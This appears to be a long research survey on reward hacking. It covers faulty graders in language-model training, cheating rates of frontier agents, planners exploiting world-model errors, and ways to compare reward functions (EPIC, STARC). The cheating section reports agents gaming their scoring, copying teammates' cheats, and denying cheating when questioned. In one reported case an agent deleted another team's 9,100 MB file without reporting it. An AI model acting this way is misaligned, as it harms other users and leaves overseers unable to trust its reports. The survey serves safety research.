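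The models received rewards for wrong programs but don't seem to have learned to seek such rewards. The share of rewards that went to wrong programs didn't grow during training, and similar mistakes already appeared in the untrained models' answers. The training method helps explain this. The model writes a group of answers to each task, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a right program and a wrong one both pass, they earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour the wrong one. All the passing programs were wrong by the stricter tests in only about 12 to 14% of groups with a passing program.

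Zhang's results come from models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, trained for 400 steps. Longer training or more capable models might give a different result.

### A grader with a known answer

To measure exactly what a faulty grader does to a model, researchers need to know the true reward for every answer. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a task built in November that makes this possible. A program allows or blocks an action based on ten features of the situation, such as the user's role. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so a computer can check them all to find which features decided each case. A language model has to explain the decision by naming those features.

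The true reward combines precision (the fraction of the named features that mattered) with recall (the fraction of the features that mattered that were named). Suppose three features decided a case and the model names eight, including those three. Its precision is 3/8 and its recall is 1, which combine into a score of 2 × 0.375 × 1 / 1.375, or 0.55. One of the faulty graders checks only whether the named features are enough to determine the decision, so it gives the same answer full marks because the eight features include all three that mattered.

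Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with each of several graders and recorded the true reward, which started at 0.731. The table shows the final true reward for each grader, with two figures where they ran the training twice.

| Grader | True reward after training |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Lacks one of the program's rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model as judge | 0.865 |
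| Misreads each feature at random, 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature at random, 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads each feature at random, 30% of the time | 0.641 |
| Checks only that the stated decision is right | 0.714 |
| Rewards recall and ignores precision | 0.692 |
| Asks only whether the named features are enough | 0.667, 0.639 |

In the first of its two runs, the last grader's score was 0.940, while the true reward fell to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. With the grader that checks only the decision, nearly every answer stated the right decision, so all the answers in a group earned the same reward, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

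The grader that lacks a rule often gives the wrong score, but it usually still ranks the better of two explanations higher, and training depends mostly on the ranking. Among graders that distorted the ranking by the same amount, those that scored answers too generously did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too harshly. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiments with other software and a second model, generous graders again did more damage. But the damage from the "enough features" grader fell from about 0.22 to between 0.02 and 0.10, and five planned attempts to explain the change failed.

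### Why the results differ

Whether a model can find a grading error and exploit it repeatedly explains much of the disagreement. If a grader reverses 15% of its verdicts at random, a right answer earns the reward 85% of the time and a wrong one 15% of the time, so training still favours right answers. According to Zhang, earlier work by Plesner and colleagues found little damage from random errors at this rate. Random errors did more harm in Arunkumar and colleagues' task, but there a 15% chance of misreading each of ten features corrupts about 80% of the grades.

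An error that recurs every time is more dangerous, because a wrong answer can then reliably earn the full reward. Zhang's weak tests also made persistent errors, but these did little measurable harm, probably because they were harder for a model to learn to exploit. Each error applied to particular wrong programs for a particular task. On the task with the most errors, the 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were all different. But naming extra features is a single habit that works on every case, and a model can learn it gradually.

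The model's ability may also matter. In one of the repeat experiments, a weaker starting model lost 0.017 to the "enough features" grader, and the same model lost 0.087 after more preparatory training. If this pattern holds more widely, tests on small models will underestimate how much a stronger model can exploit the same grader.

This explanation fits the evidence, but no single experiment has tested all of it. Plesner and colleagues, for instance, didn't measure whether their cheap graders' errors were random or exploitable. Still, the explanation suggests that a grader's error rate is a poor guide to its safety. Before training, developers should ask which simple behaviour would get the highest score on every task. This question matters even more for an agent that, at every decision, searches for the action its utility function scores highest.

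### How often finished agents cheat

Agents trained in these ways sometimes look for shortcuts. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published results for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The test, described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with its scoring, reaches the goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one example, an agent asked to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

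Gray Swan's figure for each model is the share of runs in which the model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates below for the two Claude models and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
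| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These figures show that agents don't always pursue a clearly stated task in the way the user meant, and that some models are much more reliable than others. They don't show what goal a model has instead. An agent that deletes another team's file may put free space above everything else, or it may have misunderstood what it was allowed to delete. The average also hides differences between scenarios. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would have a rate of 4%.

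Cheating rates also depend heavily on the tasks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models hacking exercises with set limits. In 475 runs per model, GPT-5.5 cheated in 11.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), the evaluation group METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of a different test.

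The same agents can behave very differently after seeing what others do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran experiments with six leading models. Among agents who learned that work passing the visible tests would count but saw no earlier work, 33% cheated. Among those who saw that a teammate's cheat had succeeded, 94% did. On a new problem with no earlier work in view, 70% of agents who had seen a successful cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had seen none. If one example changes the cheating rate this much, a single rate can't describe a fixed goal.

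Asking the agents about their goals doesn't settle what those goals are either. When UK AISI questioned models about their attempts to cheat, the models did not consistently admit to the attempts, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Even those that admitted the action often said it was allowed, which may have been an honest misunderstanding.

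## How planning exploits errors in the objective and the world model

A planner compares thousands of plans and carries out the one with the best score, so it can exploit a scoring error within a single decision. A language model needs many training steps to learn a habit that exploits the same kind of error in its grader.

### Why the best-scoring plan is overrated

Suppose a planner compares 100 equally good plans. Each plan's score is its true value plus an independent random error from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each score is right on average, but the planner picks the plan with the highest score, and that score overestimates the plan's value by about 2.5 on average. With 1,000 plans, the average overestimate is about 3.2. Decision analysts call this bias the *optimizer's curse*.

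*When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the overestimate grows roughly like $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ for *N* equally good plans with a typical error of σ, though the formula gives slightly too much at these sizes. Because the overestimate grows slowly with *N*, halving the typical error reduces it far more than halving the number of plans.

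The planner loses nothing in this example because every plan is equally good. It can lose a lot if the scores are less accurate for some plans than for others. Suppose an ordinary plan is worth 2 and gets a score of exactly 2, while strange plans, unlike anything in the training data, are worth 0 and get scores with a standard normal error. If the planner considers 10 strange plans, there is a 21% chance that at least one scores above 2. With 100, the chance is 90%. Considering more plans therefore makes the planner more likely to choose a worthless one.

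You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, prove a limit on the damage. Let *C* be a plan's true cost, $\hat C$ its predicted cost, and *g* the largest difference between the two among all the plans considered. The chosen plan $\hat u$ has a predicted cost no higher than that of the truly best plan $u^*$, so

$$C(\hat u) \le \hat C(\hat u) + g \le \hat C(u^*) + g \le C(u^*) + 2g.$$

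The chosen plan's true cost is therefore at most 2*g* above the lowest possible. But *g* depends on the worst error, which can be large even when the average error on recorded data is low. A world model can predict every recorded movement perfectly and still be very wrong about a movement nobody recorded. Overestimating a plan's cost does harm only if the planner should have chosen that plan, whereas underestimating any bad plan's cost can lead the planner to choose it.

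Other errors do no harm. If a world model adds the same amount to the cost of every plan, the ranking stays the same. When Lu and colleagues gave existing world models extra training, prediction error fell by 23% both on a block-pushing task and on a task in which an arm moves a cube. On block pushing, this closed 57% of the gap between the planner's choices and those it would have made with perfect predictions. On the cube task it closed 8%, which may have been chance.

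Ranking plans by predicted cost can also be least reliable among the plans a planner is most likely to choose. *D-JEPA* (2026) reports that among the four plans with the lowest predicted costs, the correlation between predicted and true cost was below 0.13 for both models it examined.

### Longer searches and worse plans

In November 2026, Tian and colleagues measured how often this happens in world models that other researchers had released. In their Wall task, an agent has to go through a door to reach a spot in another room. The planner was the cross-entropy method with its usual settings of 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds. Researchers normally carry out only the final plan, but Tian and colleagues also carried out the plan reached after each round, always from the same starting position.

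The drop in success mentioned earlier came from 148 of these problems with DINO-WM. Success peaked at 0.56 after 11 rounds of search, then fell to 0.39 by round 30 and 0.28 by round 60. After the peak, the true cost of the plans rose. At round 10, about 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two plans carried over to their true costs. At round 20, only 44% did, so the planner was selecting mostly for prediction errors.

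Tian and colleagues call a plan *adversarial* if the world model wrongly predicts that it will reach the goal. The name comes from adversarial examples, such as an image adjusted until a classifier confidently labels it a cat, although it looks nothing like one.

These plans are hard to spot from the prediction. Tian and colleagues tried several scores, including the predicted cost and the distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example. No score based on the prediction did better than 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The planner has already selected plans whose predicted futures look like success, so the good and bad ones look alike.

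Forbidding actions outside the range of the training data helped only partly. On Wall, the share of solved problems that the search later lost fell from 52% to 37%. On the cube task, the share stayed at 16% because the bad plans combined ordinary actions into sequences that the world model mispredicted.

Much of the trouble on Wall came from a mistake in the data. In the recorded images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions show it moving only one. The world model learned both rates, and its error on held-out data looked normal. The planner exploited the discrepancy by choosing actions that were too large. When Tian and colleagues corrected the positions and fine-tuned the model on them, success after 30 rounds rose from 0.39 to 0.82.

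### Checking a plan against its own prediction

Tian and colleagues also found a remedy that works without correcting the data. If a plan tells the agent to move ten units to the right, but the predicted states show it moving four, something is wrong. Their *round-trip check* uses a small network *g*, trained on recorded movements, to estimate from two consecutive latent states what the agent did between them. The planner then minimises

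$$\hat C(a) + \frac{\lambda}{H}\sum_{t} \big\lVert g(\hat z_t, \hat z_{t+1}) - s(a_t)\big\rVert^2,$$

where $\hat z_t$ and $\hat z_{t+1}$ are consecutive predicted states and λ sets the weight of the check. These world models predict one state for every block of five actions, so $a_t$ is a block, *H* is the number of blocks, and $s(a_t)$ is the sum of the actions in a block. The check uses the sum because many different blocks lead to the same state. For example, one step right and then two steps up ends in the same place as two steps up and then one right.

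The check added between 0.2% and 3.1% to planning time. The table gives the results for thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. CEM is the cross-entropy method. MPPI, another sampling planner, averages all its candidates and gives more weight to the cheaper ones. "Solved, then lost" is the share of problems solved by the plan from at least one round but not by the final plan. (For MPPI, this column is based on the average plan, while the success rates are for a single sampled plan.)

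| World model | Task | Planner | Solved, then lost | Success alone | Success with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 68% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| DINO-WM | Wall | CEM | 52% | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| LeWM | Arm reaching | CEM | 47% | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 32% | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| LeWM | Cube | MPPI | 17% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| LeWM | Cube | CEM | 16% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | CEM | 14% | 0.71 | 0.75 |
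| LeWM | Block pushing | CEM | 8% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| LeWM | Two rooms | CEM | 7% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| LeWM | Two rooms | MPPI | 7% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| JEPA-WM | Block pushing | CEM | 6% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| DINO-WM | Block pushing | CEM | 0% | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| DINO-WM | Maze | CEM | 0% | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The planners in the last six rows were already sound, and the check brought no significant gain. Tian and colleagues therefore suggest measuring how many solved problems a planner loses, on about 50 trial problems, before deciding whether to add the check.

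An agent that replans can also recover from a bad plan. With replanning and each search limited to 10 rounds, success on Wall was 0.88 without the check and 0.89 with it. On the cube task, the check still raised success under replanning, from 0.70 to 0.81.

The check is a learned function that the planner tries to satisfy, so a long enough search may exploit its errors too. When Tian and colleagues doubled the search to 60 rounds, success on Wall with the check fell from 0.76 to 0.65. The check can also miss a prediction that is wrong but consistent with the plan. If a world model had learned that robots can pass through closed doors, it would predict a smooth movement through the door that matched the planned actions.

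### Failures to find a good plan

A planner can also fail because it never finds the good plans, so better search often helps and limiting it can do harm. Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, noticed that the usual planner samples the five actions in a block independently. The actions partly cancel out, so most of the sampled plans make the agent jitter around instead of travelling. Yin and colleagues had the planner choose one action per block and repeat it five times. With the same world models, objectives and number of predictions, failures fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188 trials. At least 55% of the original failures were therefore avoidable without changing the world model, although given the statistical uncertainty the figure could be as low as 38%.

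How the planner uses its best candidates also matters. The cross-entropy method averages the sequences with the lowest predicted cost, while another planner that Yin and colleagues tested carries out only the single best one. With repeated actions, the averaging planner solved 21 of 24 block-pushing tasks and the other solved 6. In the single-sequence planner's plans, 35% of the five-step movements went outside the range of the training data, compared with 0.7% for the averaging planner. The true cost of the single-sequence planner's plans was also about four times the predicted cost, while the averaging planner's costs were close to its predictions. The planners differ in other ways too, but averaging probably removes some of the lucky errors that make a single plan look best.

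### A correct goal with a wrong world model

Most of the errors described so far were in the world model. A correct utility function doesn't protect against them, as with the drone that delivers a pizza into traffic. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, a robot that loses track of a hidden obstacle and predicts a clear path.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that some errors of this kind are almost unavoidable, even when the reward function is correct. Suppose the world model's ranking of policies differs from the true ranking, the model doesn't rate all policies the same, and the agent can choose among all the slight variations of some policy. Then the model ranks at least one policy above another that is actually better. This remains true if the agent considers only nearly optimal policies.

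The reversal may be too small to matter, and the paper also limits its size. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest share of probability that the world model assigns to the wrong next states. The model and reality cannot disagree about two policies by more than ε each, in opposite directions, as long as

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \le \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

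The left side is roughly the number of future steps that count towards the return. If δ is 1% and the designer tolerates a reversal worth one full step of reward (ε = 1), the limit is 11 steps. Reducing δ to 0.1% raises the limit to only about 33 steps. The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions. It gives a worst-case limit, so a particular world model may be safe over a much longer horizon.

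### A wrong goal with correct predictions

Perfect predictions don't help if the utility function is wrong. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the two-room task by replacing LeWM's learned predictor with an exact simulator. The agent planned with the usual objective, which is to minimize the latent distance to the goal picture. When the goal was 75 steps away, it succeeded in 24% of trials with the learned predictor and 19% with the exact simulator.

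The distance was misleading because some positions far from the goal have latent states close to the goal's. The planner steered the agent to one of these positions, where it got stuck. You, Tao and colleagues instead connected each recorded latent state to its nearest neighbours and measured distance along the shortest path through these connections, rather than in a straight line. With the new distance measure, the success rate rose to 94% with the learned predictor and 100% with the simulator.

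Lu and colleagues estimated how often the world model and the objective each cause bad choices by checking whether perfect predictions would have corrected them. In the released world models, prediction errors were responsible in 28% to 94% of situations, depending on the model and task, and the objective was responsible in 0% to 20%. These plans were only 25 steps long, and the two-room results suggest that the objective causes more failures when the goal is further away.

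Whether an error lies in the objective or the world model also affects which remedy to choose for learned reward models. If a language model drafts 1,000 answers and a reward model picks the best, there may be no world model, but the winning answer is still likely to be one that the reward model overrates. Better human judgments might help, but better prediction of the environment would not.

### Retraining, penalties and limits on search

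The most direct remedy is to retrain the world model on the situations that planning leads to. Agrawal and colleagues tried this in December 2025 with a gradient-based planner. They ran its plans in a simulator, added the results to the training data, and retrained the model. The planner's success rate rose from 68% to 88% in a maze, but stayed at 76% on block pushing and 80% on the Wall task.

Agrawal and colleagues' other method, training on slightly corrupted inputs, worked better. For each recorded step, they looked for a small change to the latent state and action that would most increase the prediction error, then trained the model to predict correctly despite it. Success rose to 98% in the maze, 92% on block pushing and 96% on Wall. They conclude that more data alone was not enough, and that the corrupted inputs helped by making the objective that the planner minimizes vary more smoothly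 with the actions. The planner then had fewer misleading low points to get stuck in.

Agrawal and colleagues also thought the cross-entropy method looked robust to model errors, based on measurements in the maze. This seems to contradict the results on Wall, but it is consistent with the maze results of Tian and colleagues, who found no problems there that the method solved and then lost.

An older remedy is to train several world models, called an *ensemble*, and distrust plans on which they disagree. MOPO, a 2020 method for training policies inside a world model, subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the reward:

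$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where *u* estimates how unsure the model is about the result of action *a* in state *s*. MOReL, from the same year, sends the agent to a bad state it can't leave whenever the uncertainty is too high.

These methods work only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. On block pushing, Lu and colleagues found that the errors of LeWM models trained from different random seeds had a correlation of about 0.8 among the best plans. Averaging three such models reduces the typical error by only about 7%, whereas averaging three models with independent errors would reduce it by 42%. In their tests, averaging three models and penalizing disagreement raised success from 89.6% to 92.0%, while giving one model three times as many candidates didn't help.

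Models trained on the same mislabelled data will learn the same mistake. This may be why an ensemble penalty raised success on Wall only to 0.61, compared with 0.76 for the round-trip check. An ensemble of world models also can't correct a wrong utility function that all its members use.

You, Zhang and colleagues suggest penalising plans that take the agent far from the training data. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) adjusts the actions after the search to keep them within allowed limits. Both ideas make sense when bad plans look unusual, but some of the adversarial plans used ordinary actions and had realistic predicted endings.

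The last option is to search less. On Wall, stopping the search early gave a success rate of 0.56, compared with 0.39 for the full search, but the round-trip check did better. Shorter plans and fewer candidates also give the planner fewer chances to exploit errors, but they make good plans harder to find.

In a method called *quantilisation*, the agent picks at random from the best-scoring 10%, say, of plans from a trusted source, such as recordings of careful people. No plan is then more than ten times as likely to be chosen as it was in the source. If one in a million of the source's plans is disastrous, the chance of disaster is at most one in 100,000, however wrong that plan's utility score is. But the agent gives up the very best plans and cannot do anything that never occurs in the source.

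### Incoherent behaviour or a coherent wrong goal

The experiments support Millidge's expectation of incoherent behaviour for some errors and not for others.

Errors in the world model often produce behaviour that looks incompetent. On the Wall task, the agent can end up on the wrong side of the wall, which its utility function doesn't favour. It can plan again after a new observation, and it often succeeds.

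The two-room agent behaved differently because the error was in its utility function. Better prediction made it slightly less likely to reach the intended goal. In every failed trial with the usual cost, it got trapped in a region far from the goal and stayed there until the trial ended, so an observer could reasonably conclude that it wanted to be there. The language model that learned to pad its explanations was similarly consistent, because padding earned a high score on every task.

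As with faulty graders, the dangerous errors in a utility function are the ones that recur. If the errors change unpredictably from one situation to the next, the agent will behave erratically, but if the function consistently overrates one kind of outcome, a competent planner will keep bringing that outcome about. Learned functions can contain both kinds of error, so designers can't rely on incoherence to make an agent safe. However, these agents worked on short tasks in simple environments and never had to pursue a wrong goal against opposition, so the results provide little evidence about how persistent a much more capable agent would be.

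## Testing whether two reward functions call for the same behaviour

A designer who had the intended reward function in writing could compare a learned function with it and look for recurring errors before a planner exploited them. Comparing the raw numbers doesn't work, because multiplying every reward by 1,000 doesn't change the behaviour the function calls for. Two functions can also be numerically close but call for opposite behaviour, as when one gives 0.001 for each good step and the other gives −0.001.

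*Potential shaping* can disguise a reward function more thoroughly. It gives each state *s* an arbitrary number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and changes the reward for each step from *s* to *s′* to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Suppose an agent can wait, walk between A and B, or walk from B to a goal G, where the task ends. The reward is 1 for the step from B to G and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.9. The last column of the table uses potentials of 0 for A, 5 for B and 0 for G.

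| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0 + 4.5 − 0 = 4.5 |
| B to G | 1 | 1 + 0 − 5 = −4 |
| Wait at B | 0 | 0 + 4.5 − 5 = −0.5 |
| B back to A | 0 | 0 + 0 − 5 = −5 |

The agent should still go to G, even though the shaped rewards seem to favour heading for B and avoiding G. The return for walking from A to G is 4.5 − 0.9 × 4 = 0.9, as before. Going back and forth between A and B gains nothing, because the discounted penalty for returning to A cancels the 4.5 reward for reaching B. At B, going to G is worth −4 and waiting forever is worth −5, so going to G is still better by 1.

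The added terms cancel because the agent gains a state's potential when it arrives and loses it when it leaves. Over *T* steps they add up to $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. The first term approaches zero as *T* grows, and the second depends only on the starting state. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) cites a 1999 result that any other kind of added term changes the best policies for some reward function in some environment. For a reward model that scores whole answers, the counterpart of a potential is a constant added to the score of every answer to the same prompt.

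This equivalence holds only for agents that maximise the whole return. With the shaped rewards, a planner at B that looks only 15 steps ahead never goes to G, because waiting for 15 steps gives a total reward of −3.97 and going to G gives −4. With the original rewards, it goes there at once. Many of today's planners look only a few steps ahead, so two functions that are equivalent in theory may lead them to behave differently.

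### Measuring the distance between reward functions

Researchers usually evaluate a learned reward function by training a policy on it and watching what the policy does. Gleave and colleagues point out that a good result can be misleading. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned function ranks them A, C, B. The agent correctly goes to A, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's least favourite.

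They propose comparing the functions directly with a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which has three steps:

1. **Canonicalise.** Replace each function with a standard version that is the same for all its potential-shaped variants:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where the states *S* and *S′* and the action *A* are random draws from distributions that the researcher chooses.

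2. **Normalise.** Rescale both functions to the same size, so that multiplying all rewards by a positive constant makes no difference.
3. **Measure.** Compare the results over a chosen collection of steps, the *coverage distribution*. If ρ is the correlation between the two canonical functions over those steps, the distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. It is 0 for equivalent functions and 1 for opposite ones.

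In the example above, the first step converts the original and shaped rewards to the same canonical rewards. If all nine pairs of states have equal weight, these are 0.20 for moving from A to B and 0.57 for moving from B to G. The nine pairs include impossible jumps, such as from G back to A. EPIC counts these because they might be possible in another environment.

EPIC can also distinguish reward functions that look the same in a test of behaviour. On a small grid, Gleave and colleagues compared two functions that call for the same route if the agent always moves as intended. The EPIC distance between the functions was 0.27 because one includes a penalty of 4 for falling off a cliff. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policy for that function gives up 1 unit of reward on a detour that keeps it away from the edge.

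In a larger experiment, an agent had to get round a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues learned reward functions from simulated data in several ways, measured each function's distance from the true one, and trained policies on them. The table gives the policies' average return under the true reward and the distances for three coverage distributions: steps taken by a randomly moving agent, steps taken by an expert, and a mixture of the two.

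| Reward function | Random | Expert | Mixture | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations (states only) | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Learned from demonstrations (states and actions) | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
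| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

For the four learned functions, a small distance went with a good return, including in a second maze with the wall in a different place. Gleave and colleagues designed the last function, Mirage, to make the measurement fail. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives more reward than the goal does. The random agent seldom went there and the expert had no reason to, so the distances measured with their data were smaller for Mirage than for any learned function. But a policy trained on Mirage did about as badly as the one trained on the worst learned function.

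The mixture exposed Mirage because it reached parts of the maze that the other two missed. Gleave and colleagues note that any test that treats the reward function as a black box can predict behaviour only for the steps it covers. That is a serious limitation if a planner will search beyond those steps.

EPIC does come with a guarantee. If an agent follows the best policy for $R_B$ when the intended reward is $R_A$, its regret (the return it loses) is at most

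$$16\,K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2\,\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B).$$

The bound depends on the coverage distribution through *K*, which must be large enough that neither function's best policy, at any time, takes a step more than *K* times as often as that step occurs in the distribution. If the distribution leaves out a step that one of these policies takes, no *K* is large enough and the guarantee is lost. Even with *K* = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound multiplies the distance by 1,600 times the size of the reward function. It shows that regret goes to zero as the distance does, but it is too loose to reveal much about regret at a distance of 0.03.

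### Taking the environment into account

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), which Gleave also co-wrote, criticises EPIC because EPIC can report a positive distance between two reward functions that rank all policies identically in every environment. EPIC's regret bound also depends on the size of the reward function, which may be huge even if the best and worst policies earn nearly the same return.

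STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that canonicalise, normalise and measure as EPIC does. The difference is that STARC's first step also removes changes that leave an action's *expected* reward the same. Suppose a lever opens a gate half the time and rings a bell the other half. A reward of 1 for either result is equivalent to a reward of 2 for the gate and nothing for the bell, as long as the odds stay even. One way to remove both kinds of disguise uses the value function $V^\pi$ of any fixed policy π:

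$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big],$$

where *S′* is the state that actually follows from action *a*. This measures how much better the action is than following π. In the example with A, B and G, let π choose at random between moving on and waiting. Moving on from B then scores 0.09 and waiting there scores −0.09, with either the original or the shaped rewards.

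Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove that a STARC distance *d* limits regret from both sides. Let *J*₁(π) be a policy's expected return by reward function $R_1$. If $R_2$ rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁, then switching from π₁ to π₂ loses at most

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U \cdot \big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\cdot d(R_1,R_2),$$

where *U* is a constant for the environment. There is also always some pair of policies for which the loss is at least a smaller constant times the same quantity. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret, and a distance of zero means that the two functions rank all policies identically. Any other distance with both properties equals a STARC distance up to constant factors.

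The STARC paper tested how closely 223 distances tracked the regret between the best policies, using 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments with 32 states. EPIC had a correlation of 0.778 with regret, and DARD, an earlier distance that uses some information about the environment, had 0.782. STARC had 0.856 with the same normalisation and measurement, and 0.873 with a better combination. The choice of normalisation matters a great deal, since one version of EPIC's method had a correlation of only 0.052.

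The results were less precise for a simulated robot arm with continuous movements, where the distances had to be estimated from samples. The true reward and a potential-shaped copy of it should have been 0 apart, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimated distance from the true reward was 1.26 for a function with a second, weaker target, 1.38 for a random function, and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward. The order is right, so the method can rank candidates. But a distance estimate isn't enough to establish that a candidate is safe, because the estimate can be 0.90 even for two equivalent functions.

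STARC also depends on what each action does in the environment. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues don't consider this a meaningful limitation, because sampling the results of actions is enough, and the environment used can be the one where the agent will work. That is reasonable for a robot in a known warehouse, but the guarantee no longer applies if the environment changes. For example, if the lever starts to ring the bell every time, the two lever rewards are no longer equivalent.

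### What behaviour reveals about a reward function

Both distances need an intended reward function to compare with, and Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely have one outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing reward models trained by different methods, since models that agree are more likely to be right. As with ensembles of world models, this comparison can reveal only errors that the models don't share.

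The intended reward function can also be inferred from a person's behaviour, using inverse reinforcement learning. More than one reward function always fits the same behaviour, a problem known as *partial identifiability*. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out how much of the function can be recovered, which depends on how the person's choices relate to what they want.

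If the person always acts optimally, their behaviour shows which actions are best but not how much worse the others are. A driver who stops at every red light might think that running one is slightly worse or catastrophic. In general, $R_2$ has the same optimal actions as $R_1$ exactly when there is some function ψ of the state for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R_2(s,a,S') + \gamma\,\psi(S')\big] \le \psi(s),$$

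with equality for the actions that are optimal under $R_1$ and for no others. One can choose any values ψ for the states and any penalties for the wrong actions.

A person's mistakes reveal more about their reward function than optimal behaviour alone. A common assumption, *Boltzmann rationality*, is that a person chooses each action with a probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q^*(s,a))$, where $Q^*$ is the return from taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards. With β = 1, if a driver stops at 73% of red lights, $Q^*$ is about 1 higher for stopping than for not stopping. If the driver stops at 99.9%, it is about 7 higher. Choice probabilities still can't reveal potential shaping, because it changes $Q^*$ by the same amount for every action in a state.

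Skalse and Abate find that the remaining ambiguity is harmless if the agent uses the inferred function in the environment where the person demonstrated the behaviour. They can't guarantee this in a new environment. Someone who keeps pulling the lever shows that pulling it is worthwhile on average, but not whether they want the gate or the bell.

These results assume that the observer has the right theory of how the person chooses, and a wrong one can distort the inferred reward. Suppose a traveller takes a slow direct train because they know they sometimes miss connections. An observer who assumes the traveller never makes mistakes may conclude that they dislike changing trains. Some wrong assumptions are harmless, such as a wrong β, which only rescales the inferred rewards. But Skalse and Abate prove that a small error in the assumed discount factor or the assumed effects of actions can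 cause a very large error in the inferred reward.

The shaped rewards in the earlier table show how this can happen. Suppose a person whose discount factor is 0.87 walks from A to B to G, and an observer assumes it is 0.9. The shaped rewards explain the walk perfectly under that assumption. But for an agent that uses the person's real discount factor, waiting at B forever gives a return of −0.5/0.13 = −3.85, while going to G gives −4, so the agent stops at B and never reaches the goal. Psychological research suggests that people don't discount at a constant rate, so any constant discount factor the observer assumes is bound to be somewhat wrong.

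### Proxies that can never mislead

Since nobody can recover a person's reward function exactly, a designer might settle for a simpler proxy that leaves things out but never favours a worse policy over a better one. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when such a proxy exists. They call a pair of reward functions *hackable* if the two functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and *unhackable* otherwise. If the proxy and the true reward function are unhackable, switching to a policy with a higher proxy return never reduces the true return.

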